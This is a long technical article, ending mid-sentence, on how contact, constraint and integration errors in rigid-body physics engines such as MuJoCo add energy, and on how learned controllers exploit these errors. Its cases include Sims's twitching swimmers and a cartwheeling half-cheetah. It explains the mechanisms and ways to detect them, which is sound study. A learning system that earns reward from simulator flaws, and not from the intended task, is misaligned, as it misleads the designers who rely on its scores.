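# Contact, constraint and integration errors in rigid-body simulators that learned controllers exploit

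## What a physics simulator computes in one step, and why training finds its errors

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that computes how bodies move when motors, gravity and other bodies act on them. Most engines in robotics treat each part of a machine as a rigid body, one that cannot bend or dent, and advance time in small steps. The length of a step, called the timestep and written h, is often one or a few thousandths of a second.

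Roboticists and animators use these engines to produce learned controllers, or policies, which are control rules found by an automatic search instead of designed by a programmer. The search may be reinforcement learning, which adjusts the controller by trial and error to increase a reward (a numerical score such as distance walked). It may also be an evolutionary algorithm, which copies and mutates the best members of a population, or an optimiser that follows gradients. Nearly all of this happens in simulation because hardware is slow and breaks. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) equates that with months of continuous operation on a real machine. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training in simulation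 takes days or years of simulated time and billions of calls to the engine.

Each of those billions of calls only approximates real physics. A controller sometimes earns its reward from errors in the approximation, which give it energy, grip or support that a real body would not have. Researchers call this exploiting the simulator.

### One step of a two-legged robot

Two lists of numbers describe the robot at any instant: its configuration q (the joint angles, plus the position and orientation of the torso) and its velocity v. A step begins when the controller reads the state and sets the motor torques τ. As long as nothing touches anything, the motion follows

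$$M(q)\,\frac{dv}{dt} + c(q,v) = \tau .$$

The matrix M holds the robot's inertia, including the way that accelerating one joint drags on the others. The term c collects gravity and the centrifugal and Coriolis effects of moving limbs. Engineers have this part well in hand: according to Le Lidec and colleagues, a modern processor computes the free acceleration of a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom in a few microseconds. Multiplying that acceleration by the timestep gives the free velocity,

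$$v_{\text{free}} = v + h\,M^{-1}(\tau - c),$$

which is the velocity the robot would have at the end of the step if it could fall straight through the floor.

Next, the simulator detects collisions. For every pair of shapes that overlap or nearly touch, it computes a signed distance d (negative when they overlap), the direction perpendicular to the surfaces, and the points where forces will act. Two flat rectangular feet on a floor might give eight such points, one for each corner. The contact Jacobian, a matrix J, converts the robot's joint velocities into the velocities of those points.

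The engine then needs the contact forces f. They change the velocities at the contact points according to

$$v_c^{+} = J\,v_{\text{free}} + h\,G f, \qquad G = J M^{-1} J^{\top}.$$

The Delassus matrix, G, describes how much a push at one contact changes the velocity at every other. For example, a push under the left heel moves the left toe and, through the hips, the right foot. Most of the problems in this subject start in the contact solver, the algorithm that searches for a suitable f.

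Integration finishes the step. The engine adds the effect of the contact forces to the free velocity and moves the robot along the result:

$$v^{+} = v_{\text{free}} + h\,M^{-1}J^{\top} f, \qquad q^{+} = q + h\,v^{+}.$$

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) reports that most simulation frameworks use this scheme, semi-implicit (or symplectic) Euler. Engines implement it differently. MuJoCo, an engine popular in learning research, computes the acceleration at the current instant and then integrates it over the timestep.

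Suppose a 50 kg robot stands still and the time step h is 0.002 s. Over one step, gravity alone would give it a free velocity of 0.0196 m/s downwards. To bring that back to zero within the step, the solver has to supply an upward force of 50 × 0.0196 / 0.002, or about 490 N, which is the robot's weight. The engine calculates this force afresh 500 times per simulated second, with no stored rule that floors hold things up, so any error in the calculation makes the support wrong.

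The engine also doesn't compute what happens between steps. Event-driven methods instead find the exact time of each impact and restart the calculation there. Most modern robotics engines don't use these methods because, as Le Lidec and colleagues note, predicting every collision in a complex scene is intractable.

### The three laws of ideal contact

Three laws usually define what the solver should find for rigid bodies. In the formulas, the subscript n marks the component perpendicular to the surface (the normal component), and t marks the component along it.

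The Signorini condition states that bodies push on each other but never pull, that they never overlap, and that they push only while they touch. If the gap at the end of the step is d + h vₙ⁺, then

$$f_n \ge 0, \qquad d + h\,v_n^{+} \ge 0, \qquad f_n\,(d + h\,v_n^{+}) = 0 .$$

The product in the last expression means that either the gap is open and the force is zero, or the gap is exactly closed and the force can be zero or any positive value.

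Coulomb's law limits the sideways force to a fixed multiple of the normal force:

$$\lVert f_t \rVert \le \mu f_n ,$$

where μ is the friction coefficient of the pair of surfaces. Drawn in three dimensions, the forces that satisfy this inequality fill a cone with its tip at the contact point, the friction cone. For the 50 kg robot on a floor with μ = 0.8, the limit is about 392 N.

The third law is the maximum dissipation principle, which Le Lidec and colleagues credit to Jean-Jacques Moreau. Among all the sideways forces that Coulomb's law allows, friction is the one that removes energy fastest:

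$$f_t = \arg\min_{\lVert g \rVert \le \mu f_n} \; g^{\top} v_t^{+} .$$

For a sliding contact, the minimum occurs when friction is at its limit, $\mu f_n$, and points opposite to the sliding velocity, so $f_t = -\mu f_n v_t^{+}/\lVert v_t^{+}\rVert$. The robot's feet stay still if holding them takes 300 N, but they slip if it would take 500 N, because friction can't exceed its limit of 392 N. While they slip, friction stays at 392 N and opposes the motion.

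Under these laws, each contact point can stick, slide or take off. If a foot touches a fixed floor without overlapping it, the normal force is either zero or just stops the foot's approach, so it adds no energy, and friction removes energy whenever the foot slides. So if a simulated robot gains energy from standing on a motionless floor, the engine has violated at least one of the laws.

The laws themselves summarize how contacts behave. Real contact forces come from repulsion between atoms and from microscopic bumps that adhere and interlock, which is why Beker and colleagues call the practical models "phenomenological". Le Lidec and colleagues acknowledge that the principles remain open to discussion, but say that experimenters have generally tested them and that they are arguably better than their relaxations. A simulator can therefore be wrong because the ideal laws differ from the behavior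 of real matter, or because the engine's calculations depart from those laws. Most of the errors that controllers exploit are of the second kind.

### Why engines relax the laws

Each law is simple and a single contact is manageable, but many contacts at once are difficult to solve because the answer to each depends on the others.

The contact laws do not give force as a function of motion. A foot at rest on the floor is compatible with any upward force, so a program can't calculate the force from the foot's position. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the relation as an infinitely steep graph. The program could instead guess which of three options each contact takes and check the guess, but eight contact points give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and every sliding point also needs a direction. The right combination depends on the contact velocities at the end of the step, which are also unknown.

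Beker and colleagues rewrite the problem as two linked ones, one for the normal forces and one for friction. If the slip directions and the friction limits μfₙ were known in advance, the two would merge into a single convex problem, meaning one in which every local minimum is a global one, and standard methods would solve it. They are not known in advance, since the friction limit depends on the normal force, which itself depends (through G) on friction. The full problem is not convex, and Beker and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time is sure to grow only moderately with the number of contacts.

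The exact problem also does not always have a unique solution. For a box resting on four corners, several divisions of the load produce the same motion, and with friction even the motion is sometimes ambiguous. The result then depends on details of the solver, such as its starting guess or the order in which it processes the contacts. For bodies wedged between opposing surfaces, a solution may not exist.

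An engine that must finish a step in microseconds therefore solves something easier. Le Lidec and colleagues sort the common choices by the law that each one sacrifices:

- Linear complementarity models keep the Signorini condition and replace the round friction cone with a flat-sided pyramid, which distorts both Coulomb's law and the direction of friction.
- Cone complementarity models, the family to which MuJoCo and Drake belong, keep the cone and maximum dissipation and give up Signorini for sliding contacts.
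- RaiSim, an engine for legged robots, keeps Signorini and the cone and gives up maximum dissipation.

According to its documentation, MuJoCo uses its own formulation because it reduces to a convex problem, whereas the usual complementarity problems are NP-hard (no fast general method is known for solving them).

A few engines are designed to satisfy all three laws. Beker and colleagues describe a scheme, with versions in the simulators Simple and Kamino, that repeatedly solves a relaxed problem and corrects it, so that if it converges, it reaches an exact solution. Methods for the nonconvex problem lack the convergence guarantees of convex optimisation, though, and a solver that must run fast stops early anyway. Even an exact solution would depend on a finite timestep and on the contact points supplied by collision detection. So every engine relaxes something, and engines differ in what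 they relax and by how much.

### Why training finds the errors

An approximation that is harmless in ordinary use can still cause problems when a search algorithm runs on the simulator. Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, gave the classic demonstration in the 1990s by evolving populations of several hundred virtual creatures built from blocks. Sims (1994) mentions outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating" in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. In a technical paper the same year, he warned that energy leaks, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures."

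The reason is statistical and has nothing to do with cunning. Write the score of controller i in simulation as

$$S_i = T_i + e_i ,$$

where Tᵢ is what its behaviour would earn under the true physics and eᵢ is the simulator's error on that behaviour. Training ranks controllers by S, since S is all there is to rank by. A controller can rise by walking better or by walking in a way that the engine gets wrong in its favour, and the two kinds of gain look identical in the score.

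Suppose that 1,000 candidates are all equally good, so that T is the same for each, and that their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The simulator is then unbiased: on average it neither flatters nor penalises. But the candidate with the highest score is simply the one with the largest error. As Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows, its expected overstatement is σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a convenient formula for that maximum,

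$$m_N \approx \bigl(0.2069\,\ln(\ln N) + 0.942\bigr)^4 ,$$

which for N = 1,000 comes to 3.24. If every candidate would really walk at 1.00 m/s and the engine's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the winner should clock about 1.16 m/s. This is not bad luck that a second draw would probably avoid. The chance that the winner's error stays below two standard deviations is 0.977 to the power 1,000, or roughly one in ten billion.

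The factor is 1.5 for ten candidates, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million, so searching more candidates increases the overstatement, but by less with each one added. An accurately scored candidate can still lose to others whose scores are too high. Arbuzov considers ten bidders, one of whom has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only when the other nine all estimate too low, which happens in about one contest in five hundred. A gait that the engine reproduces exactly has the same chance of beating nine equally good gaits that the engine reproduces with errors.

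Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in business decisions, where the chosen project disappoints on average even if every forecast was unbiased. Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the effect. If λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality, Arbuzov's result for the winner's overstatement is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;m_N$. With λ = 0.5, when true differences are as wide as the errors, the best of 1,000 is overrated by about 2.3σ. It is also truly better than average by the same amount, so half of its measured lead is error. With λ = 0.9, the overstatement falls to about 1.0σ.

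Actual training differs from the toy model in several ways, most of which make the problem worse. The same behaviour in the same engine mostly produces the same error, so averaging over more episodes doesn't remove it. The errors probably have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, because an engine may be nearly exact for ordinary walking and wildly wrong for some odd posture. Training also repeatedly makes variants of the best behaviour and selects among them, rather than picking once from a fixed pool, so a small accidental gain from an error can grow over thousands of rounds until the behaviour depends entirely on that error.

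That last mechanism can make a model fail even when it looks accurate on ordinary data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs what it calls a stylised case, in which an estimated model passes the usual accuracy and calibration checks on randomly sampled choices. Optimising against the model then pushes the choice into a region where the model is much less accurate. The predicted outcome there is high but the realised performance is zero, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

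Something similar happened with a walking robot in a learned simulator. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks trained on recordings to predict the motion of the four-legged ANYmal D. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Policies trained inside some of these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes outside them. The failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a working policy. A rigid-body engine does not extrapolate from recordings, so its errors have different causes, but the policy search drifts towards the unreliable region in the same way. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) makes the corresponding argument for a robotic fish with a low-fidelity water model, in which anything the model can't penalise is "free reward". There,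 a policy with direct control of the motor commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor did not reproduce. The paper notes that its experiments do not prove the general claim.

The selection argument only partly supports Sims's "inevitably", because it establishes the direction of the bias but not that training will find every flaw. An error matters only if it raises the reward and the search can reach it, so a bug that needs an exact and otherwise useless sequence of movements may go undiscovered for years. Running billions of steps makes discovery more likely, since a fault that appears once in a million steps appears about a thousand times in a billion.

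### Exploitation, badly chosen rewards and ordinary mismatch

Simulator exploitation means earning reward through behaviour that works only because the simulator departs from the physics it is meant to model. Two other failures are similar enough to be confused with it.

A badly chosen reward can produce strange behavior even when the physics is correct. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, some adding a somersault for distance. A real tower of blocks would fall just as fast and score just as well. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature use up the energy of its initial stance before scoring began. His twitching swimmers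 and the jumpers that launched themselves by knocking their own parts together, however, moved in ways no real body could.

Lehman and colleagues discuss the two kinds separately, and their aircraft brake example shows why this is useful. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to control the cable that brakes a plane as it lands on a carrier. The algorithm found near-perfect solutions almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the program recorded a landing with no mechanical stress. The goal of low stress was sensible, and rewording it would not have fixed the arithmetic.

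*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats simulator bugs as one class of a broader failure, in which a system satisfies the literal task but not its intent. Its example is a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The paper counts the training environment as part of the task specification and attributes the fault to a "failure of abstraction", a wrong assumption that the designer may not have noticed making. This fairly describes what the cases have in common, but treating simulator errors separately is more practical for someone who has to fix one, because the fix is better physics rather than a new reward.

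Ordinary mismatch with reality can also look like exploitation. Every engine has some masses, frictions and delays slightly wrong, and a controller can fail on hardware for that reason without having gained anything from the error in training. *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation* (2026) notes that even small modelling inaccuracies can make robot arms under direct torque control unstable or unsafe. The paper's method fits friction, inertia and gravity compensation to recorded motions before training, and it significantly improved tracking on a seven-jointed Franka Emika Panda arm.

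A failure on the real machine is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, because mismatch also causes failures. Better evidence is how large the gap between simulated and true reward is and how it changes during training. Plain mismatch produces about as large a gap for an untrained or hand-written controller as for a trained one, whereas exploitation makes the gap grow during training. If the controller is exploiting an error, correcting that error also makes the simulated reward collapse. Many real cases will fall between the two. For example, a simulated floor with too much grip helps every walker a little, and a controller that trains on it for long enough may come to depend on the extra grip without doing anything that looks strange.

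## How time-stepping errors add energy

A physics engine computes the forces on a robot once per step and treats them as constant until the next. Real forces change during the step. For example, a spring pulls harder as it stretches, and water resists a paddle less as the paddle slows. Ignoring these changes causes only a small error in any single step, but with some methods the error always has the same sign and builds up into mechanical energy that no motor or outside force supplied. This is called energy injection. How much energy a controller can gain this way depends on the method, the timestep and how fast the controller makes things move.

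### Four ways to step a spring

The usual test case is a mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. It oscillates at a natural frequency ω = √(k/m), in radians per second, and its energy E = ½m(v² + ω²x²) should stay constant.

Explicit Euler, the simplest method, uses the old position and the old velocity for everything:

$$x^{+} = x + h\,v, \qquad v^{+} = v - h\,\omega^2 x .$$

To get the new energy, square both lines and add them. The cross terms cancel, leaving

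$$(v^{+})^2 + \omega^2 (x^{+})^2 = \bigl(1 + h^2\omega^2\bigr)\bigl(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2\bigr).$$

So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², wherever the mass is in its swing. At ω = 30 rad/s (about five swings a second) and h = 10 ms, the energy grows by 9% per step. Over the 100 steps in a simulated second, it grows by a factor of about 5,500. Shortening the step to 1 ms still leaves a factor of 2.5 per second. The growth rate is roughly hω² per second, so it is proportional to the step size and to the square of the vibration frequency.

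The mass gains energy because the engine applies the spring's pull from the start of each step for the whole step. As the mass moves outwards, the spring's pull increases, so the applied pull is too weak and the mass goes too far. On the way back, the spring's pull decreases, so the applied pull is too strong and the mass returns too fast.

Semi-implicit Euler, the scheme most engines use, changes one symbol. It moves the mass with the new velocity:

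$$v^{+} = v - h\,\omega^2 x, \qquad x^{+} = x + h\,v^{+} .$$

MuJoCo's *Computation*, the engine's account of its own methods, calls this strictly better than explicit Euler. It does not conserve the true energy, but it does exactly conserve a slightly different quantity,

$$v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\,\omega^2 x v .$$

At hω = 0.3 the true energy therefore swings by about 15% either way within each cycle and always comes back. But x and v are guaranteed to stay bounded only when hω is below 2, where a constant value of this expression describes an ellipse. Above 2 it describes a hyperbola, and x and v can grow without limit. A spring therefore needs more than about three steps per oscillation. There is little sign of trouble as hω approaches 2, but at hω = 2.1 the swing reverses and grows by 88% in every step.

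Implicit Euler also evaluates the force at the end of the step, which means solving an equation for it:

$$v^{+} = v - h\,\omega^2 x^{+}, \qquad x^{+} = x + h\,v^{+} .$$

The same algebra now gives a factor of 1/(1 + h²ω²). Energy falls whatever the step length, so this method can't blow up on a spring, but it also damps motion that should persist.

Fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4) samples the dynamics four times per step. If y stands for the whole state and F(y) for its rate of change, then

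$$k_1 = F(y), \quad k_2 = F\!\left(y + \tfrac{h}{2}k_1\right), \quad k_3 = F\!\left(y + \tfrac{h}{2}k_2\right), \quad k_4 = F(y + h k_3),$$

$$y^{+} = y + \tfrac{h}{6}\,(k_1 + 2k_2 + 2k_3 + k_4).$$

| Method | Energy factor per step | At hω = 0.3 | Bounded when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 + (hω)² | 1.09 | never |
| Semi-implicit Euler | varies, with no trend | about ±15% over a cycle | hω < 2 |
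| Implicit Euler | 1 / (1 + (hω)²) | 0.917 | always |
| RK4 | 1 − (hω)⁶/72 + (hω)⁸/576 | 0.99999 | hω < 2.83 |

RK4 is often the best choice for smooth motion. Its accuracy depends on forces varying smoothly within each step, so it can lose accuracy when a foot hits the floor partway through one. It also takes more computation. According to MuJoCo's programming guide, Runge-Kutta has to evaluate the entire dynamics several times per step, including any feedback law that sets the motors.

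### Damping that speeds things up

Dampers and drag remove energy in the real world, so adding some seems a safe way to calm a simulation. But a damping force also goes stale during a step. For a mass slowed by a force −bv, the explicit update is

$$v^{+} = \left(1 - \frac{h b}{m}\right) v .$$

If hb/m is below 1, the mass slows down as it should. Between 1 and 2, it reverses direction every step but still loses speed. Above 2, it reverses every step and speeds up. At hb/m = 2.5, each step multiplies the energy by 2.25. The implicit version, $v^{+} = v/(1 + hb/m)$, slows the mass at any step length.

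Water drag makes the problem worse because it grows with the square of speed. If the drag force is cv², the effective b is c|v|, and the stability limit becomes a speed, 2m/(hc). For a square paddle 10 cm across and 1 cm thick, with a mass of 0.1 kg and c = 5 kg/m, the limit at h = 10 ms is 4 m/s. Below that speed, the simulated drag slows the paddle. Above it, the drag reverses the paddle's direction and increases its speed. A controller can't change c or h, but it can exceed the limit by swinging the paddle faster.

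Springs and dampers also share a single budget. Under semi-implicit Euler with explicit damping, the motion stays bounded only if

$$h^2\omega^2 + 2\,\frac{h b}{m} < 4 ,$$

so raising the damping on a stiff joint that has begun to shake can push it over the limit.

Motor models have the same weakness. Many simulated actuators pass their command through a filter that closes the gap to the target with a time constant t. Under explicit Euler, this filter follows the damping equation with h/t in place of hb/m. By that equation, the filter overshoots when t < h and diverges only when t < h/2, although MuJoCo's documentation gives t < h as the condition for divergence. MuJoCo also offers an exact version of the filter, which is stable for any positive t.

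### How a controller reaches the unstable region

Learned controllers for legged robots often send each joint a target angle q*, which a position servo turns into a torque, τ = k_p(q* − q) − k_d q̇. The integrator then has to solve a spring-damper system, with the limb's moment of inertia I in place of the mass. The system's natural frequency is ω = √(k_p/I), which is very high for a light limb on a stiff servo.

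Posture changes that frequency. Suppose a servo has k_p = 100 N·m/rad and k_d = 0.2 N·m·s/rad, the timestep is 10 ms, and the outstretched leg has an inertia of 0.01 kg·m². Then hω = 1, the left side of the stability condition is 1.4, and the joint is stable. If the leg folds so that its mass is half as far from the joint, the inertia falls to a quarter. Now hω = 2, the left side is 5.6, and any small oscillation grows 2.7-fold per step. A designer who tests the joint only with the leg straight would miss the instability. A training run that tries millions of postures will eventually fold the leg, and if the resulting kick moves the robot forwards, the reward goes up.

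Torque limits usually prevent the joint's motion from growing without bound. Instead, the joint vibrates, reversing direction on every step. The vibration has a period of exactly two timesteps, so its frequency is 50 Hz at h = 10 ms. A vibration whose frequency changes with the timestep comes from the integrator rather than the robot.

The best-known case comes from Karl Sims's work on evolving virtual swimmers. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, recount that his simulator at first used "a simple Euler method", which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate errors in fast motion. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. By the time Sims published in 1994, he was using a Runge-Kutta method that adjusts the step size based on an estimate of the error.

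The algebra fits this story well. Energy growth of hω² per second is faster for quick movements, and small parts have a lot of surface for their mass, so drag on them reaches its stability limit first. But the anecdote includes no energy measurements, and we can't tell from it which form of Euler Sims used or which force was adding energy. The person who wrote and repaired the integrator recalls that it was at fault, which is good evidence but not enough to choose between spring-like growth and unstable drag.

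Taylor and Massey report the same problem in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. In 1999 and 2000 they rebuilt Sims's system on MathEngine, a commercial engine, driving the joints with servos and generally using a step of 0.05 s. With that step, semi-implicit Euler is stable only for springs with natural frequencies below 40 rad/s, and the paddle above would pass its drag limit at 0.8 m/s. They tried various ways to limit the joint forces, but some creatures still evolved movements too fast and forceful for the engine to resolve at that step, and their parts flew off in random directions.

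Taylor and Massey counted the engine's instability warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation if the count passed a threshold or if the creature's parts reached implausible speeds. The score was based on distance travelled, so without these checks an exploding creature could have won. The checks catch only severe failures, so a creature that gains a few extra joules per second stays under both thresholds and still reproduces.

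### Spinning bodies

Semi-implicit Euler's good behaviour on springs does not carry over to rotation. A free body with three different moments of inertia, such as a book thrown into the air, tumbles even when nothing pushes it. With Ω for its angular velocity and I now for its 3 × 3 inertia matrix, both measured in axes fixed to the body, the motion follows

$$I\,\frac{d\Omega}{dt} = -\,\Omega \times (I\,\Omega).$$

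The right-hand side is the gyroscopic torque. It is always perpendicular to Ω, so it does no work and the kinetic energy stays constant. An explicit step breaks this. If α is the angular acceleration at the start of the step and Ω⁺ = Ω + hα, then

$$\tfrac12\,\Omega^{+\top} I\,\Omega^{+} = \tfrac12\,\Omega^{\top} I\,\Omega + h\,\Omega^{\top} I \alpha + \tfrac12 h^2 \alpha^{\top} I \alpha .$$

The middle term is zero because the torque is perpendicular to Ω. The last term is positive unless the body spins exactly about one of its principal axes, in which case α is zero. So a tumbling body gains energy in every step. Moving the body with its new velocity fixes this problem for the spring but doesn't help here, because the torque depends on the velocity and not on the orientation.

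For a body with moments of inertia in the ratio 1:2:3 and a spin of 50 rad/s with equal components along the three axes, a 2 ms step adds 0.19% to the energy. The percentage gain per step rises with the square of the spin, so the growth accelerates. Even at the initial rate, the energy would double in about three quarters of a second. In an example from MuJoCo's documentation, a simulation of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges under the engine's Euler option.

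In jointed machines, moving links exert related forces on each other, the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, and integrating these explicitly can also add energy. A controller can therefore earn more reward in the simulator than it should by flinging its limbs about or tumbling in mid-air.

### The energy balance

All these errors have a common symptom, and a simulator's user can look for it without knowing the cause. The mechanical energy of the robot is

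$$E = \tfrac12\, v^{\top} M(q)\, v + U(q),$$

where U covers height and any springs, including springs that stand in for contact. Over a step, subtract the work that the motors and outside forces did:

$$R = E_{t+h} - E_t - W_{\text{motor}} - W_{\text{outside}} .$$

Friction, damping, drag and inelastic impacts all make R negative. Nothing in the physics can make it positive, so a positive R means that the simulator has added energy.

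The work needs some care. For a motor torque τ held constant over a step, the right formula is

$$W_{\text{motor}} = h\,\tau^{\top}\,\frac{v_t + v_{t+h}}{2},$$

because it matches the change in kinetic energy exactly when the inertia is constant. Using only the starting velocity produces false alarms. A 20 N force on a 0.2 kg limb at 10 ms steps would appear to inject 0.1 J per step, or 10 W, out of nothing but bookkeeping. Semi-implicit Euler's harmless wobble also makes R slightly positive in some steps and negative in others, so the sum over a whole stride is more informative than any single value.

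In a steady gait on level ground, the mechanical energy E is the same at the end of each stride as at the start, so the motors must supply at least as much energy as is lost during the stride. A simulated swimmer that holds 3 m/s against 20 N of drag needs 60 W from its motors. If they deliver only 15 W, the physics engine is adding the other 45 W.

An unstable servo can pass this test. Its torque counts as motor work, so the energy balances even while the joint oscillates with more power than any real motor could produce. Comparing the motor power with what the hardware can deliver catches this error.

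The balance also reveals errors unrelated to the timestep. MuJoCo lets users describe joint damping by a polynomial, with a resisting force of av + bv|v| + cv³, but does not check that the force always opposes motion. With a = 1, b = −3 and c = 1, the force pushes in the direction of motion at every speed between about 0.4 and 2.6 rad/s, and at 1.5 rad/s it adds 2.8 W. Someone who fits such a curve to noisy measurements could accidentally create a damper that adds energy. Halving the timestep helps to distinguish this error from integration errors, which shrink while a badly fitted damper keeps delivering the same power.

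### The cartwheeling half-cheetah

The half-cheetah, a standard test for learning algorithms, is a two-legged runner in MuJoCo that moves only in a vertical plane and earns reward for forward speed. In a widely shared example from 2021, a half-cheetah controller broke the simulator, a failure that is much easier to notice than to explain.

In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied how to tune a learning algorithm's settings automatically. The algorithm, PETS, trains neural networks to predict what the engine will do, then plans by trying out action sequences on those predictions. Each run consisted of 300 trials of 1,000 steps. Agents that learned a fast running gait scored around 10,000. Some tuned agents instead learned to cartwheel continuously, and the top five from the most successful tuning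 method averaged around 50,000. Since the reward is essentially forward speed, a score of 50,000 over 1,000 steps means roughly 50 m/s, or 180 km/h.

In some runs, the speed grew so high that the simulation ended in a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the same work, explains that chained cartwheels build up so much speed that the simulator "can't keep up and breaks". It also reproduces the kind of warning that MuJoCo printed: "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC". QACC is the engine's name for the joint accelerations.

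One variant of the tuning method returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped sharply. When this variant tuned the settings of the planning step, its agents did not learn to roll, and most finished with a score typical of running, around 10,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of agents that stumbled, because agents have to fall over before they can learn to cartwheel.

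They attribute the result to a bug, which they place in MuJoCo in one passage and in the half-cheetah environment in another, and write that it lets the forward speed go to infinity. But they do not trace the bug to the integrator, the contact model or anything else, and they report no energy balance or repeat run with a shorter timestep. The warning doesn't identify the cause either, since it appears once the accelerations are already absurd. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a later essay on the result, treats it as simulator exploitation and adds no mechanism.

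The cartwheel may be physically valid for a body with very strong motors and no risk of injury, in which case the problem lies in the reward and the motor model, and the overflow is only a consequence. Or the speed may itself come from injected energy. Integration error is a plausible source: a body rolling at 50 m/s like a wheel of half a metre's radius spins at 100 rad/s, so it turns through one radian, or 57 degrees, in a 10 ms step. Gyroscopic error vanishes for motion in a plane, so it can't be the cause, but errors in handling the centrifugal forces between the links or the contacts with the ground could be. Running the same controller at half and a quarter of the timestep would largely settle the question. If it still reached 50 m/s, integration error would explain little of the speed.

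### MuJoCo's integrators

MuJoCo now has five integrators. Three of them share a formula that treats velocity-dependent forces implicitly:

$$v^{+} = v + h\,(M + hD)^{-1} M\,a ,$$

where a is the acceleration at the start of the step and D describes how strongly forces oppose changes in velocity. For a simple damper D = b, and the formula reduces to the implicit version above, which never diverges.

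The three differ in what D contains. Euler includes only joint damping and remains mainly for older models. Implicit includes nearly all velocity-dependent forces, such as Coriolis and centrifugal forces, but not contacts and constraints. Implicitfast, which MuJoCo recommends for most models, omits the Coriolis and centrifugal terms because they take a lot of computation and rarely matter. MuJoCo's developers found that the fourth option, RK4, works better on systems that conserve energy, even when they equalized computation by giving the single-step methods a timestep four times shorter. In one of their examples, a complicated pendulum diverges quickly under Euler and implicitfast, loses energy under implicit, and conserves it well under RK4. With large velocity-dependent forces, the ranking can reverse.

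Tumbling bodies needed separate treatment. MuJoCo's *Changelog* describes a midpoint rule, added in April 2026, that conserved the kinetic energy of free bodies to machine precision when no outside torque acted. But the rule held outside forces constant through each step, which made bodies gain energy in contact or in fluid. In May the developers restricted it to the implicitfast integrator and switched it off in fluids. In July they replaced it with a method that includes the gyroscopic terms in the implicit solve. Spinning free bodies no longer gain energy, and tumbling ones now lose a little per step, in proportion to (h|Ω|)². The fix applies only to bodies with no jointed parts attached, such as a thrown box, so it doesn't cover a somersaulting humanoid under implicitfast.

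None of those four methods is implicit in position, so stiff springs and servos still face a limit of about hω = 2. The discrete integrator, new in September 2026, removes it. With K for the stiffness of springs and servos, f for all forces other than contacts and constraints, and f_c for the contact and constraint forces, MuJoCo solves

$$(M + hD + h^2 K)\,a = f - hK v + J^{\top} f_c , \qquad v^{+} = v + h\,a, \qquad q^{+} = q + h\,v^{+} .$$

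The term h²K acts like extra inertia that grows with the stiffness and slows the joint's response enough to keep it stable. The contact solver now uses the same enlarged inertia as the servos. Joint and tendon springs, position servos and the spring-like constraints that represent contacts all stay stable at timesteps far beyond the old limit.

The drawback is that the scheme adds damping. For a single spring it is exactly implicit Euler, which multiplies the spring's energy by 1/(1 + h²ω²) each step. At small steps this amounts to adding a damping ratio of hω/2, where a ratio of 1 is just enough to prevent oscillation. For a 30 rad/s spring at h = 2 ms the added ratio is only 0.03, yet the spring loses 83% of its energy in a second. A simulated robot with springy legs would rebound too little. The excess damping may also suppress the shaking that some servo gains would cause in a real leg,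 so training would have no reason to avoid those gains.

The method also leaves Coriolis and centrifugal terms out of the implicit part, so MuJoCo's developers suggest the implicit option for mechanisms where those terms dominate. With projected Gauss-Seidel, one of the engine's contact solvers, the method omits the tendon and actuator terms too and treats their forces explicitly. K includes only the stiffness modeled in the engine. If a training script computes servo torques itself and passes them in as plain torques, K omits the servo's stiffness and the old limit still applies.

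## Soft contact: sinking into surfaces and being thrown out

In a robot simulation, the stiffest spring is often the one that models contact between the feet and the floor. A foot coming down at 2 m/s moves 4 mm in a 2 ms step, so it may already be below the floor when the engine first detects the contact. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, engines that advance in steps can prevent such overlaps only by moving the bodies back onto the surface afterwards. This requires repeating the collision detection, which takes too much computation for most robotics applications.

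Physics engines let bodies overlap a little and then push them apart. The contact is soft if the push depends on how far they overlap. The push does work on the robot using energy that no motor supplies. Engines produce it in roughly three ways: with a spring, with a correction to the velocity, or, in MuJoCo, with a softened version of the contact problem.

### Springs and dampers

The simplest choice is a penalty force. If p is the penetration depth, meaning how far the two bodies overlap, and vₙ is the speed at which they separate, the engine applies

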